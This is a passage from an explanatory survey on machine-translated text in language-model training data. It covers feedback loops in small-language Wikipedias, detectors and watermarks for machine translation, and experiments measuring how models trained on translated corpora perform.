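| Machines write many of the pages | Counts for Yiddish, editors' and journalists' estimates for several Wikipedias | That other small languages are similar |
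| The pages enter training data | Machine-translated Yiddish in mC4, heavy use of Wikipedia in *FineWeb2* | How much of this text commercial developers keep |
| The pages make models worse | Llama and the translated Yiddish pages lack the same words | That the pages caused the loss |
| Worse models produce worse pages | Poor tools produced unintelligible Greenlandic articles | That those tools were poor because of earlier bad pages |
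| The cycle repeats and quality declines | Nothing in a real small language | The whole step |

The third link has a serious rival explanation, which is that models are bad at small languages because there is so little text in them. *M-GATE* (2026) tests how well language models translate into 29 languages. Scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl. German scored 0.88 and Fijian 0.29. Scarcity alone could produce this pattern, but the smallest languages probably also have the highest share of machine translation, so the correlation cannot separate the two causes. Maltese scored about 0.74 despite a tiny share of the crawl. *M-GATE* suggests that carefully prepared translations and support from EU institutions may explain this. If so, a small language can do well if it has enough good text.

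The loop also need not become a spiral. Suppose a translation system trained only on native text would get a share b of its sentences wrong. If a share m of the training text comes from the previous system, and the new system copies a fraction c of the errors in it, then

new error rate = b + c · m · (old error rate).

If b, c and m stay constant and c · m is below one, the error rate settles at b / (1 − c · m). With b at 10% and every error copied (c = 1), it would settle at about 14% if machines wrote 30% of the text (m = 0.3), and at 25% if they wrote 60%. If the system copied only half the errors, the rates would be about 12% and 14%. Krestnikov's experiments suggest that c is higher for errors that always take the same form, as many translation errors do.

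In this crude model, a language suffers most if machines write nearly all its text and new systems copy their predecessors faithfully. Better methods lower b, and Thompson and colleagues note that translation technology improved dramatically over the previous decade. In languages where that has happened, the loop may only have slowed the improvement.

Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Losing our Tail, Again*, argues that losing rare words and grammatical forms is a greater danger than high error rates. This loss is a form of model collapse, in which models trained on machine output gradually lose the less common parts of the original data. The shortage of Hebrew-origin words in machine-made Yiddish looks like one round of this process, though it is unknown whether a second round would make it worse. *Position* (2026), a paper on model collapse in low-resource communities, describes a preliminary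 experiment in which adding 5,000 generated samples per language shifted the low-resource languages most. It still treats the effect on multilingual models as an open question.

People can interrupt the loop by removing bad pages before a crawler finds them. *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes a 404 Media report that Wikipedia editors have restricted a number of paid contributors whose AI translations introduced errors into articles. But this work requires editors who can read the language, and the Greenlandic edition had only one active administrator.

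## Telling machine translation from human writing

Editors of a small Wikipedia can recognise a bad translation by reading it, but a developer with billions of pages needs software. One method counts how many languages a sentence appears in, but it works only if the crawl contains the other versions. A detector that needs only the text itself would be more widely useful. Researchers have built accurate detectors of translated text for years, but most of them solve a different problem from the one a corpus builder has.

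### Translated or machine-translated

Telling translated text from native text is the older problem. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Valentini, Wright and colleagues, 2026) did this with support vector machines, simple classifiers that learn a boundary between two classes. The features included how often each function word (such as "the" or "of") and each sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech occurs. On chunks of about 2,000 tokens from European Parliament speeches, the classifiers were right 99.4% of the time for English, 99.8% for German and Spanish, and almost always for Greek.

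Accuracy for Pashto was 87.5%. The Pashto extracts were fewer and only ten sentences long. The native examples also came from the Pashto Wikipedia, so if some of those articles were translations, as in other small editions, part of the training data was mislabeled.

Similar methods scored over 95% for English and French in *Found in Translation* (2017), again on chunks of about 2,000 tokens. Shorter texts are harder to classify. In *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty*, Kunilovskaya (2026) cites accuracies of 80.0% for English and 88.8% for German on speeches of about 700 tokens. Accuracy also drops dramatically when the subject, genre or source language differs from the training data, according to *Unsupervised Identification of Translationese* (2016).

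Even a perfect classifier of this kind could not distinguish human translation from machine translation. Valentini and colleagues trained theirs only on human translations, so it should flag a carefully translated novel as readily as the output of Google Translate. Kunilovskaya notes that translationese is largely independent of translation quality, so using the classifier as a filter would remove good translations too. In a small language, this could delete the Bible and much of the other carefully edited text. The filter would also flag some text written by chatbots, because Valentini and colleagues found traces of translationese in generated text in all five languages.

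Separating machine translations from human ones is harder because both contain translationese. The detector has to find whatever differences remain.

### A test with seven translation systems

*Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen, 2026), the most thorough recent test, compares two kinds of detector. The first is a large language model prompted to say whether a person or a machine translated a text. The second is a much smaller encoder, either mDeBERTa or XLM-R, fine-tuned for this task.

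For English and Spanish, the encoders were trained on 110,000 sentences from EU legislation. About half were human translations, and the rest were machine translations of the same source sentences, so the encoders could not use subject matter to tell them apart. The machine translations came from four open models: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and NLLB-200.

The English tests used 600 human translations each from legislation, medical courses and conversational text. Spanish had similar tests for legislation and medicine. The machine versions came from the same four models and from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose translations the encoders had not been trained on. These three commercial models were also the prompted detectors.

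Swahili and Afrikaans had much less data. Yemanberhan and colleagues trained separate encoders on 3,000 sentences per language from FLORES+, a translation benchmark, and tested them on FLORES+ and conversational text. These tests included only the four familiar translation systems.

The main results are human recall, the share of human translations that a detector labels as human, and machine recall, the share of machine translations that it labels as machine-made. Their average is called balanced accuracy, and random guessing would score 50%.

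### Prompted language models

The table gives the range across the three prompted models, first without examples and then with six labelled examples in the prompt.

| Text | Human recall, no examples | Machine recall, no examples | Human recall, six examples | Machine recall, six examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, legislative | 68–74% | 16–23% | 80–83% | 16–22% |
| English, medical | 86–90% | 15–17% | 77–81% | 5–34% |
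| English, conversational | 80–83% | 14–30% | 80–82% | 16–22% |
| Spanish, legislative | 84–88% | 57–60% | 61–65% | 36–37% |
| Spanish, medical | 79–82% | 56–59% | 63–67% | 25–41% |
| Afrikaans, both sets | 78–82% | 23–33% | 69–78% | 23–29% |
| Swahili, both sets | 73–83% | 14–46% | 61–80% | 16–48% |

The models recognised most human translations, but mainly because they labelled nearly everything as human. When given no examples, Claude Opus 4 labelled 23% of the machine translations of English legislation as machine-translated, but also 26% of the human ones. All three models scored slightly below 50% on that test, the score expected from guessing.

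Spanish was the exception, with a balanced accuracy of around 70%. Adding examples to the prompt lowered it to about 50%. Yemanberhan and colleagues suspect the models are sensitive to the prompt's wording or the choice of examples, and do not treat the drop as a stable result.

The prompted models date from 2025 and apparently judged single sentences, since the study leaves longer prompts to future work. Newer models may detect machine translation better, but they probably also translate better.

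### Fine-tuned encoders

The encoders did better, especially when they received several sentences at once. The study tested them on single sentences and on chunks of up to 300 tokens, typically two to five sentences. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Text | mDeBERTa, sentences | mDeBERTa, chunks | XLM-R, sentences | XLM-R, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, legislative | 66% | 80% | 71% | 66% |
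| English, medical | 52% | 74% | 51% | 86% |
| English, conversational | 58% | 76% | 54% | 80% |
| Spanish, legislative | 65% | 69% | 64% | 77% |
| Spanish, medical | 67% | 78% | 66% | 80% |
| Afrikaans, FLORES+ | 67% | 97% | 64% | 87% |
| Afrikaans, conversational | 67% | 94% | 75% | 80% |
| Swahili, FLORES+ | 66% | 73% | 64% | 75% |
| Swahili, conversational | 59% | 62% | 55% | 84% |

On single English sentences outside legislation, the encoders were hardly better than chance. They classified only 33% to 41% of the human translations correctly and labelled the rest as machine translations, the opposite mistake from the prompted models. The only human translations in their training data were legal texts, so they may have learned to associate human translation with legal style.

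The detector also missed more translations from systems it was not trained on. On single sentences, machine recall was 9 to 11 percentage points lower for the three commercial models than for the four systems used in training. On chunks it was 6 to 12 points lower, so longer input barely narrowed the gap. The commercial models are also much stronger, so their translations could be harder to detect because they are better rather than because they are new to the detector.

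Chunks may be easier to classify than single sentences simply because they contain more clues, even if each clue is weak. On English legislation, mDeBERTa correctly identified 60% of human sentences and 72% of machine-translated ones, a balanced accuracy of 66%. If it judged five sentences independently and took a majority vote, its balanced accuracy would rise to about 77%, close to the 80% it reached on chunks.

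Voting cannot explain why XLM-R rose from 51% to 86% on medical text, because combining near-random guesses gains almost nothing. Yemanberhan and colleagues suggest that some signals appear only across sentences. Chunks do not reliably help, however. XLM-R got worse with them on English legislation, the domain it was trained on, as its machine recall fell from 83% to 58%.

Every chunk in the study was either all human or all machine translation, but many web pages are mixed, for example when an editor corrects a machine draft. The researchers could not rule out that some of the human translations had also started as machine output. They cite earlier research which found that edited machine output can resemble machine translation more than unaided human translation does.

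### What a filter would leave behind

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents, half of them machine-translated, and a detector correctly labels 80% of the human-written documents and 30% of the machine-translated ones. These are roughly the figures for a prompted model in English when it performs well. Deleting every document flagged as machine-translated removes 100 human-written documents and 150 machine translations. The remaining 750 documents include 350 machine translations, so the corpus is still 47% machine-translated, and 40% of the deleted documents were human-written.

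In general, if h is human recall and m is machine recall, then

machine-to-human ratio after filtering = ratio before filtering × (1 − m) / h.

The filter helps only if h and m add up to more than 100%. The next table shows the same calculation for results from the study.

| Detector | Human recall | Machine recall | Human documents removed | Machine documents removed | Machine share afterwards |
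|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 80% | 30% | 100 | 150 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4, English legislative, no examples | 74% | 23% | 130 | 115 | 51% |
| XLM-R, English medical sentences | 33% | 69% | 334 | 346 | 48% |
| mDeBERTa, English legislative chunks | 71% | 90% | 143 | 450 | 12% |
| XLM-R, English medical chunks | 76% | 97% | 123 | 483 | 4% |

Filtering with Claude Opus 4 would make the corpus slightly worse. Filtering with XLM-R on single medical sentences would delete two-thirds of the human text for almost no benefit. The detectors that read chunks would be useful here, although they would still remove about a quarter of the human documents.

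That loss matters more when machine translations are rare. If they made up 50 of every 1,000 documents, mDeBERTa with the figures above would remove 45 of them along with 272 human documents. A developer could instead delete only the documents with the highest machine-translation scores, but the study reports results for only one cutoff. Publishing each document's score, as HPLT does with its register labels, would let users choose their own cutoff.

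The calculation also assumes that a detector mistakes all human text for machine translation as often as it does the human translations in the test. Most human text on the web is not translated, and the study did not test how often the detectors misclassify such text. A classifier could first flag translated pages, and the machine-translation detector could then be applied only to those. This should keep most untranslated text in long documents from being misclassified, but errors in the first step would carry over to the second.

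### Better translations are harder to detect

Yemanberhan and colleagues also sorted the machine translations into three quality groups by COMET score. With examples in the prompt, the three language models detected 45–46% of the low-quality translations but only 15–17% of the high-quality ones. mDeBERTa's detection rate on chunks fell from 88% for low-quality translations to 55% for high-quality ones.

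This link is partly due to how COMET works. In this study it compared each machine translation with the source and with a human translation, so a high score partly means that the machine version resembles the human one and is therefore harder to tell apart from it.

The link with quality did not hold for every detector. The encoders' detection rates on single sentences stayed at about 70% to 76% whatever the quality, and XLM-R on chunks caught 80% to 83% in all three groups. These detectors must rely on something other than obvious translation mistakes. Their recall was still lower on the commercial models, which suggests that those models' better translations were not the only cause.

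A detector that mostly catches bad translations is more useful to a corpus builder than its overall recall suggests, since it removes the text with the most errors. But it would tend to keep a fluent sentence with one wrong word, such as "Mrs. Thorne left the bank by the river". It would also become less effective as translation systems improve, even if the new translations still used a narrow vocabulary or came from worthless articles.

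### Traces in the page code

A web page's code can show much more clearly than its text whether the page was machine translated. Some translation plug-ins leave recognisable tags in the pages they produce. Bitextor's *warc2text*, a tool that extracts text from crawl files, lets developers list such tags and drop every page that contains one. Each rule names a tag, one of its attributes and a pattern to look for in the attribute's value. The example in the documentation removes pages with a "meta" tag whose "name" attribute is "translation-stats".

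Such a rule does not depend on how good the translation is, and it should rarely delete human text by mistake. But it misses any translation that someone pasted into an ordinary page. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* explains that HPLT 2.0 removed pages with these signs before extracting the text, so the 3.3% of English documents that its register classifier labelled as machine-translated had already passed the code check. The HPLT developers describe their removal of machine-generated text as limited.

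In *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction* (2011), Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues at Google searched the web for pairs of documents that were translations of each other and checked the page code for translation plug-ins. Of the content paired with English, plug-ins had produced 50.6% in Tagalog, 44.5% in Hindi and 41.9% in Galician. The researchers noted that these are shares of translated pairs, not of everything online in those languages.

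### Google's proposal to watermark translations

Google was using translated web pages to train its translation system, so the system could learn to repeat its own mistakes. Venugopal and colleagues proposed hiding a statistical mark in every translation so that Google could recognise its own output later and leave it out of training.

The method works because a sentence usually has several good translations. The system produced 100 candidates for each sentence. A secret function, called a hash, turned each candidate into a fixed but random-looking string of ones and zeros, and the system favoured candidates whose strings had more ones. If "Mrs. Thorne left the bench by the river at noon" and "At noon Mrs. Thorne left the riverside bench" were about equally good, it would pick the one whose string had more ones, and a reader would notice nothing unusual.

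To check a document, Google would apply the same hash and count the ones. In ordinary text, about half the bits should be ones. The probability of getting at least x ones among n bits by chance is

p = Σ C(n, i) · (1/2)ⁿ, summed from i = x to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of n. The researchers treated a document as watermarked if p was below 5%. With 100 bits, this takes at least 59 ones. With 1,000 bits, 527 are enough, so a longer document can reveal a much weaker bias.

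Hashing a whole sentence means that changing a single word produces a completely different string. Venugopal and colleagues therefore also tried hashing overlapping runs of three to five words, so that an edit would affect only the runs around it. For French, this lowered recall from 85% to 77% at the same small loss of translation quality (0.2 points on BLEU, which scores word overlap with human translations). They expected the shorter runs to make detection more reliable on edited text, but they did not test this.

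Across four languages, the reported recall was above 80%, with 5% to 8% of unmarked text wrongly flagged. In the 1,000-document example, a detector with 80% recall and a 6% false alarm rate would remove 400 machine translations and 30 human documents. About 18% of the remaining corpus would be machine-translated. At its accuracy on legislative chunks, mDeBERTa would leave a somewhat smaller share of machine translations but remove about five times as many human documents.

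This comparison assumes that all the machine translations carry the watermark. In practice, the method finds only translations from a system that adds the watermark, so it misses unmarked translations that are already online. Only someone who knows the secret hash can check for the watermark. The method would have helped Google avoid retraining on its own output, but an outside developer could use it to filter Common Crawl only if translation companies marked their output and shared a way to detect the mark.

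## Language models trained on machine-translated text

Whether developers should filter out machine translations depends on what a language model learns from them. Several research groups have tested this by machine-translating a large corpus and training models on the output. These models are worse at predicting native text, but they often do as well as other models on reasoning tests, or better.

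### English translated from 24 languages

Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, trained small English models on text translated from 24 languages, including Swedish, Tamil and Zulu. The translations came from FineTranslations, a dataset that Hugging Face made by translating much of FineWeb2 into English with the language model Gemma 3 27B. Each model had 125 million parameters and was trained on 100 megabytes or one gigabyte of text translated from a single language. Kunz also trained two baseline models on the same amounts of English text from FineWeb.

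Developers usually translate text from English into other languages. Kunz translated into English instead because English has the best tests. Translation software also works best when translating into English, so Kunz considers the results close to an upper bound on how good translated data can be.

The first measure was perplexity on native English text from web pages and three Wikimedia projects. The second was BLiMP, a grammar test of sentence pairs that differ in one point, such as "Mrs. Thorne leaves the bench" and "Mrs. Thorne leave the bench". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the lower perplexity, and guessing would score 50%. The table shows the range across the translated models. Five languages had too little text for the one-gigabyte test, so the last column covers the other 19.

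| Test | Native, 100 MB | Translated, 100 MB | Native, 1 GB | Translated, 1 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, web pages | 29.1 | 38.2–79.4 | 15.3 | 21.0–26.0 |
| Perplexity, Wikibooks | 19.1 | 20.1–28.2 | 12.7 | 14.2–16.1 |
| Perplexity, Wikivoyage | 24.1 | 25.9–39.6 | 15.6 | 16.9–21.5 |
| Perplexity, Wikinews | 18.4 | 19.4–28.9 | 11.8 | 13.3–15.4 |
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 67.1% | 63.3–67.7% | 75.4% | 69.0–74.4% |

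No model trained on translated text matched the baseline's perplexity on any of the four kinds of text. The gap was widest on web pages from FineWeb, but that comparison favours the baseline, which was trained on other FineWeb pages.

At 100 megabytes, the models trained on translations from Swedish, Tamil and Northern Sámi scored slightly higher than the baseline on grammar, and the worst model scored less than four points below it.

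Perplexity and grammar-pair scores can disagree because a grammar pair tests only which of two sentences a model gives the higher probability. Suppose a model trained on native text gives "leaves" a probability of 10% after "Mrs. Thorne" and gives "leave" 1%, while a model trained on translations gives them 4% and 0.4%. Both models give the correct form ten times the probability of the wrong one, so both pass. But the second model is much worse at predicting the native sentence, so its perplexity is higher.

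Some of the grammar in BLiMP was also too hard for models this small, so their scores on it can't show much about the effect of their training text. One part tests limits on where a question word can come from, which rule out sentences like "What did she meet the man who bought?" Most models trained on translated text scored between 40% and 49% on it, below the 50% expected from guessing.

### What changes with ten times more text

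At one gigabyte, every model trained on translated text scored below the baseline on grammar. The Swedish model was again the best, one point below the baseline, and the Javanese model was the worst of the 19, more than six points below. Training on native text therefore gave an advantage in grammar that the smaller test had not shown.

Perplexity fell for all the models. On web pages, the gap between the baseline and the Swedish model narrowed from 9.2 points to 5.7, which looks like progress. But perplexity is a multiplicative scale, so the ratio is more informative:

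extra bits per token = log₂(PP translated / PP native).

Averaged over the 19 languages, models trained on translated text had a perplexity 53% above the baseline with 100 megabytes of training text and 54% above it with one gigabyte. Both figures equal about 0.6 extra bits per token. These models improved with more text, but their relative gap to the baseline did not narrow.

The baseline's two scores also give a rough idea of what translated text is worth. If the logarithm of perplexity falls in a straight line as the logarithm of the amount of text grows, a model with perplexity PP on web pages has learned as much as it would have from

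native equivalent = 100 MB × 10^[(ln 29.06 − ln PP) / (ln 29.06 − ln 15.25)].

The Swedish model trained on one gigabyte has a perplexity of 20.96, which corresponds to training on about 320 megabytes of native text. The same calculation with the Wikibooks scores gives about 490 megabytes. These estimates are rough because they rely on a line through two points, but both suggest that a model can still learn a good deal about native English from translated text.

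### The effect of the source language

The best predictor of perplexity was how well Gemma translates from the source language. Kunz measured this with chrF, which compares the letter sequences in a translation with those in a human translation. At one gigabyte, the correlation between chrF and perplexity on web pages was −0.82, meaning that models trained on better translations tended to predict web text better. Translation quality did not predict grammar scores.

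Grammar scores depended more on how closely the source language's sentence structure resembles that of English. Their correlation with structural similarity was 0.61 at one gigabyte and almost zero at 100 megabytes. Kunz recommends choosing a structurally similar source when grammar is a priority. The evidence is limited, because only 17 languages had the necessary data, the correlation dropped to 0.32 when Kunz compared rankings instead of scores, and Tamil came second despite being very unlike English.

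Kunz also tested each model on text translated from the other languages. Models did somewhat better when the two source languages had similar structures, which Kunz takes as evidence that translated English has "dialects". The correlations were weak, at about −0.25 and −0.23, and shared subject matter may explain part of them. For example, the text translated from Telugu mentioned people's names almost twice as often as native English web text. Models trained on translations from the neighbouring languages Kannada and Tamil did better on it than most other models, perhaps because their training text contained the same names.

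FineWeb2 has no test for machine translation, so some of the text in Kunz's experiment may have been translated from English into a small language and then back into English. This could have contributed to the very high perplexities for Upper Sorbian and Northern Sámi, although both languages also had very little text.

### Early results from Hindi and Gujarati

Doshi, Dabre and Bhattacharyya (2024), in *Do Not Worry if You Do Not Have Data*, had already found that translated text could nearly replace native text for some purposes. They translated English web pages into Hindi and Gujarati, and Hindi pages into English. They then pretrained models of 28 or 85 million parameters and trained each one further on specific tasks, such as classifying news articles. The table gives average scores on language understanding.

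| Language | Native text | Translated | Translated and filtered | Filtered, plus 10% native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 77.6 | 74.3 | 76.6 | 77.5 |
| Gujarati | 80.0 | 77.7 | 79.6 | 80.2 |
| English (from Hindi) | 76.9 | 71.8 | 74.6 | 75.8 |

The filter was a small language model trained on native text. It scored the translations by perplexity and evidently removed enough bad text to help. The models in the last column received the native text at the end of training. They also trained on 10% more text in total, so some of their improvement may come from the larger amount.

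The averages don't show the weakness of translated training text on CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if English sentences are acceptable. The model trained on native text scored 40.3 and the one trained on filtered translations scored 34.0, which the extra native text raised only to 35.8. Kunz later investigated this weakness in more detail. English translated from Gujarati was considerably worse overall than English translated from Hindi, possibly because the translation system handled Gujarati less well.

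### Reasoning scores and their limits

In *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) translated about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu into nine languages, one sentence at a time. The translations and the English originals formed a corpus of 1.7 trillion tokens called TransWebEdu. The researchers trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on this corpus and compared it with multilingual models and with models built for particular languages.

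Afterwards they continued training on a mixture of translations and ordinary web text in the same ten languages. The web text made up about 45 billion tokens, less than 3% of the total. The table gives accuracy before and after this stage.

| Test | Translated corpus only | After ordinary web text | Rival models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, average of nine languages | 43.8% | 44.8% | 36.8–43.8% |
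| Reasoning, Swahili | 44.4% | 44.4% | 37.1–40.6% |
| Reasoning, French | 46.1% | 46.8% | 40.3–49.8% |
| French grammar and vocabulary | 65.1% | 74.8% | 72.3–79.4% |
| Indonesian cultural reasoning | 48.8% | 57.6% | 52.5–62.6% |
| Global-MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 25.7% | 26.5% | 25.2–47.3% |

On average, the model trained only on TransWebEdu matched Gemma, which has twice as many parameters, and beat Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. In the final version of their paper, Wang and colleagues also claim that the model matches the newer Gemma 3.

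The TransWebEdu model was trained on far less data than its rivals, with 1.5 trillion tokens compared with 9 trillion for Llama 3.2 and 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. But those totals cover all languages, and most of the rivals' text was probably English. The TransWebEdu model was trained on about 150 billion tokens in each language, so it may well have had more Swahili than any of its rivals. French allows a fairer comparison. CroissantLLM, which was trained on about 1.5 trillion tokens of French, scored 45.7% on reasoning in French, slightly below the TransWebEdu model's 46.1%.

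The model's other results are weaker. It scored lower than every other model tested on French grammar and vocabulary. It also came last on the Indonesian test, for which native speakers wrote questions about cause and effect in local situations. Each question had two possible answers, so its score of 48.8% was no better than guessing.

Both scores improved substantially after training on the ordinary web text. That text was also much more varied than educational pages, so its being native may not be the only reason for the gains. Some of it may not have been native, since the Indonesian part came from the mC4 corpus, whose Yiddish pages were at least 30% machine-translated.

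The reasoning tests also do not show that the model could recall more facts. On Global-MMLU, it did no better than guessing, which scores 25%. Its score rose to 32.3% after further training that included multiple-choice questions, code and question-answer pairs, so the test's format may have been part of the difficulty. The higher score was still below Qwen2.5's 47.3%.

### Larger models, simpler sources and later native text

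In *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, Velasco and Roque (2025) tested whether larger models trained on machine-translated text only get better at imitating its quirks. They trained models of 124, 355 and 774 million parameters on English text translated into Indonesian and Tamil, then measured how well the models predicted native text. With ordinary translations, the larger models generally predicted native text better, although the improvement slowed at the largest size. The models had evidently learned something about the language itself along with the quirks of the translations.

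Velasco and Roque also tried simplifying the English before translating it, since simple sentences should produce fewer translation errors. They had Llama 3.1 rewrite the source text with shorter sentences and more common words, which cut the number of distinct words from 12.7 million to 9.6 million. Models trained on translations of the simplified text were worse at predicting native text at every model size. The loss of variety apparently mattered more than any gain in translation accuracy, though the rewriting also sometimes dropped or invented information, which may have contributed to the worse results.

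The third experiment is the most useful for languages with little text. After training on translations, the models were trained further on a limited amount of native text (one billion tokens for Indonesian and 2.5 billion for Tamil). They then predicted native text better than models trained only on that same native text. The Tamil models also did better than those trained on five billion native tokens.

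The results for the largest models show what this later training could and could not repair:

| Test | Native only | Translated only | Translated, then native |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian grammar | 57.4% | 49.7% | 54.5% |
| Tamil grammar | 70.9% | 62.8% | 72.8% |
| Tamil sentiment | 86.2% | 90.6% | 92.1% |
| Indonesian inference | 56.6% | 61.6% | 61.4% |
| Indonesian toxicity | 54.7% | 45.2% | 48.3% |

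In the inference test, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in the toxicity test, it classifies a comment as hateful, merely rude or harmless. Only toxicity detection remained far behind after the native training. Insults depend heavily on local usage, so a model learns little from English web pages about what counts as an insult in Indonesian.

Small differences in the table mean little. In Tamil grammar, for example, the middle-sized native model scored almost nine points below the smallest one, which suggests that the test is noisy. Velasco and Roque trained all the models on translated examples for sentiment, inference and toxicity. This may have favored the models already trained on translations, although the final test questions were not translated from English.

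### Why translated text can beat native text

The largest recent comparison helps explain why the two sets of results are compatible. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 100 billion tokens of high-quality English web text into 36 languages, producing some 4.8 trillion tokens. They trained 2.15-billion-parameter models on either these translations or HPLT 2.0, for 100 billion tokens each.

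Across Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translations matched the final score of the HPLT models after only 28 billion tokens. At the end of training, their average benchmark score was about 15% higher. Each model was trained only once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large.

The English pages had received the highest scores from a set of quality classifiers, while HPLT 2.0 is a much broader sample of the web, so this result does not show that translation improves text. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate the effect of translation from that of better sources. The "native" corpus also contains some machine translations.

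Training on translated text has also helped in German, which has plenty of text of its own. *KletterMix* (Kraus, Härle and colleagues, 2026) describes a German corpus of 725 billion tokens, translated from an English corpus with a carefully balanced mixture of sources. In matched tests, models trained on it did better than models trained on established German corpora. Kraus and colleagues argue that crawling more German pages does not automatically reproduce the variety and balance of the best English collections. By translating, they in effect reused the selection work that other developers had already done for English.

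Kunz's experiment gave translated text no such advantage. The translated pages came from FineWeb2 and the native ones from FineWeb, two similarly filtered web corpora, and the tests measured fluency rather than reasoning. Under these conditions, models trained on native text did better.

Hugging Face, which made FineTranslations, reached a more favourable conclusion about it. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FineTranslations, a Trillion-Token Multilingual Parallel Text Dataset* (2026), models trained on the translated English performed comparably to models trained on FineWeb in Hugging Face's internal experiments. InfoQ gives no scores and does not name the tests. If they were the usual benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the result does not contradict Kunz, because a model can learn how photosynthesis works even from clumsy sentences. The full dataset should also be more varied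 than text from any single language, since it draws on more than 500 languages, and Hugging Face applied quality classifiers to some of them.

The usefulness of translated text also depends on how much native text is available. Kunz compared equal amounts of the two, which is the right way to isolate the effect of translation, but a developer working on Maltese can't choose between equal amounts. The Maltese part of MultiSynt/MT is 182 times as large as that of HPLT 3.0. By the rough estimate above, a gigabyte translated from Swedish into English was as useful as about a third to a half of a gigabyte of native text. Even if Maltese translations were only a twentieth as useful as native text, they would add the equivalent of about nine times the Maltese text in HPLT.

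### What translated benchmarks can hide

Many tests in languages other than English are translated from English tests. This can favour models trained on translated text, because the questions tend to concern subjects that are common on English web pages and may be worded like the translated sentences in the training data. A Swedish model trained on translated American pages has an advantage on a translated American school exam, even if it can answer few questions about Sweden.

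Idahl and colleagues found some evidence for this. They converted benchmark questions and training documents into vectors and found that the documents closest to each question came more often from the translated corpus than from HPLT. This shows that the benchmarks resemble the translated corpus more, but it does not prove that the similar documents helped the models answer. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed passages from the English source that overlapped with the test questions, which ruled out copied questions as the cause of the gains.

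On tests of Norwegian idioms and local knowledge, by contrast, models trained on native text did better in both written forms of Norwegian. But when Idahl and colleagues used standard English tests adapted to Norway, models trained on translated data sometimes still did better. Changing the names and places in a test is apparently not enough to make it a test of local knowledge. The Indonesian questions in Wang and colleagues' study had the same weakness, even though native speakers had written them from scratch.

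Standard benchmarks also fail to distinguish models trained on good translations from those trained on mediocre ones. Idahl and colleagues had native speakers of seven languages rate six translation systems without knowing which was which. Speakers of all seven languages preferred Tower+, a large language model specialised in translation, to the much smaller OPUS-MT. Yet Swedish models trained on the output of the two systems had indistinguishable benchmark scores. Wang and colleagues found a similar result in four languages. Models trained on translations by a general language model averaged 47.2%, and those trained on translations by a small sentence-level system averaged 46.7%.

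The difference reappeared when Idahl and colleagues had a language model judge how fluently the trained models wrote, with the models trained on better translations ranking higher. Its ratings showed no deficit compared with the model trained on HPLT, which is good evidence that translated text need not produce obviously bad prose. But a language model may be a poor judge of whether a sentence sounds native.

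Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann (2026), in *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*, tested this kind of judgement with pairs of Swedish sentences, each made up of a translation that followed the English too closely and an idiomatic alternative. Smaller Swedish and multilingual models often gave the unidiomatic version the higher probability. They did so more often when the prompt included the English original, but the preference frequently remained without it. If larger models have a weaker form of the same preference, using them as judges could hide the fault researchers want to find.

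### Which harms researchers have shown

The Swedish result suggests that models can learn to produce translationese even without an English sentence to follow. It does not show how they learned it. Possible sources are translated web pages, translated examples in later training, and the large amount of English in their data. In earlier experiments cited by Kunz, models trained to follow instructions with translated examples became less likely to choose idiomatic wording, which supports the second possibility.

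There is strong evidence that machine-translated training text has a smaller vocabulary than native text. In Kunz's experiment, 100 megabytes of native English contained about 836,000 distinct words, while the translated corpora contained between 351,000 and 611,000. Part of the difference may come from the subjects of the original pages. At 100 megabytes, models trained on less varied text also had higher perplexity, but this relationship disappeared at one gigabyte. Kunz did not have the models generate text, so the experiment does not show that they used a smaller vocabulary themselves. It is better established that models trained on translations fit native text less well, because Kunz measured this in the trained models and found it for every source language.

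Mistranslations can put false statements into the training data, which raises the concern that models trained on translated text will hallucinate, or state false things as fact, more often. This remains unproven, because none of these experiments compared how often models trained on native and translated text made false statements. Wang and colleagues included TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but only as one of many tests in an average.

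Doshi and colleagues cite hallucination as one reason researchers had been reluctant to pretrain models on machine-made text. They expected translation to reduce the problem, because a translator starts from a real document while a chatbot may invent the whole text. This is plausible, but it depends on the translator. To test it directly, researchers could translate a set of documents into another language and back, then train one model on the originals and another on the translated versions. Factual questions about the documents would show how many facts the translations had damaged and whether the second model made more mistakes.

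### How far the results apply to crawled translations

These experiments are an imperfect guide to the effects of machine translations that developers collect from the web by accident. Idahl, Wang, Kraus and their colleagues all chose good English sources to translate, whereas much of the translated text in web crawls comes from pages of little value. The improvements in reasoning they found are therefore almost no evidence for keeping crawled translations.

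Poor translation limits the reasoning results less than one might expect. The Tamil system that Velasco and Roque used scored only 4.6 on BLEU, compared with 38.7 for the Indonesian one. BLEU scores are not directly comparable across languages, but 4.6 is very low. Even so, models trained on the Tamil system's output judged sentiment better than models trained on native text. A rough translation may be enough to teach a model which words belong together. It is less likely to teach fluency, since Kunz found that worse translations went with higher perplexity. Translated pages in web crawls often come from older or weaker systems than Gemma, so they probably resemble native text less closely than Kunz's translations did.

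Crawls also mix translated and native text, while most of these experiments compared a fully translated corpus with a native one. In a widely used language such as English, there may be enough native text to make the effect of the translations very small. In a less widely used language, the mixture may be closer to the one in Kunz's experiment, but with worse translations.

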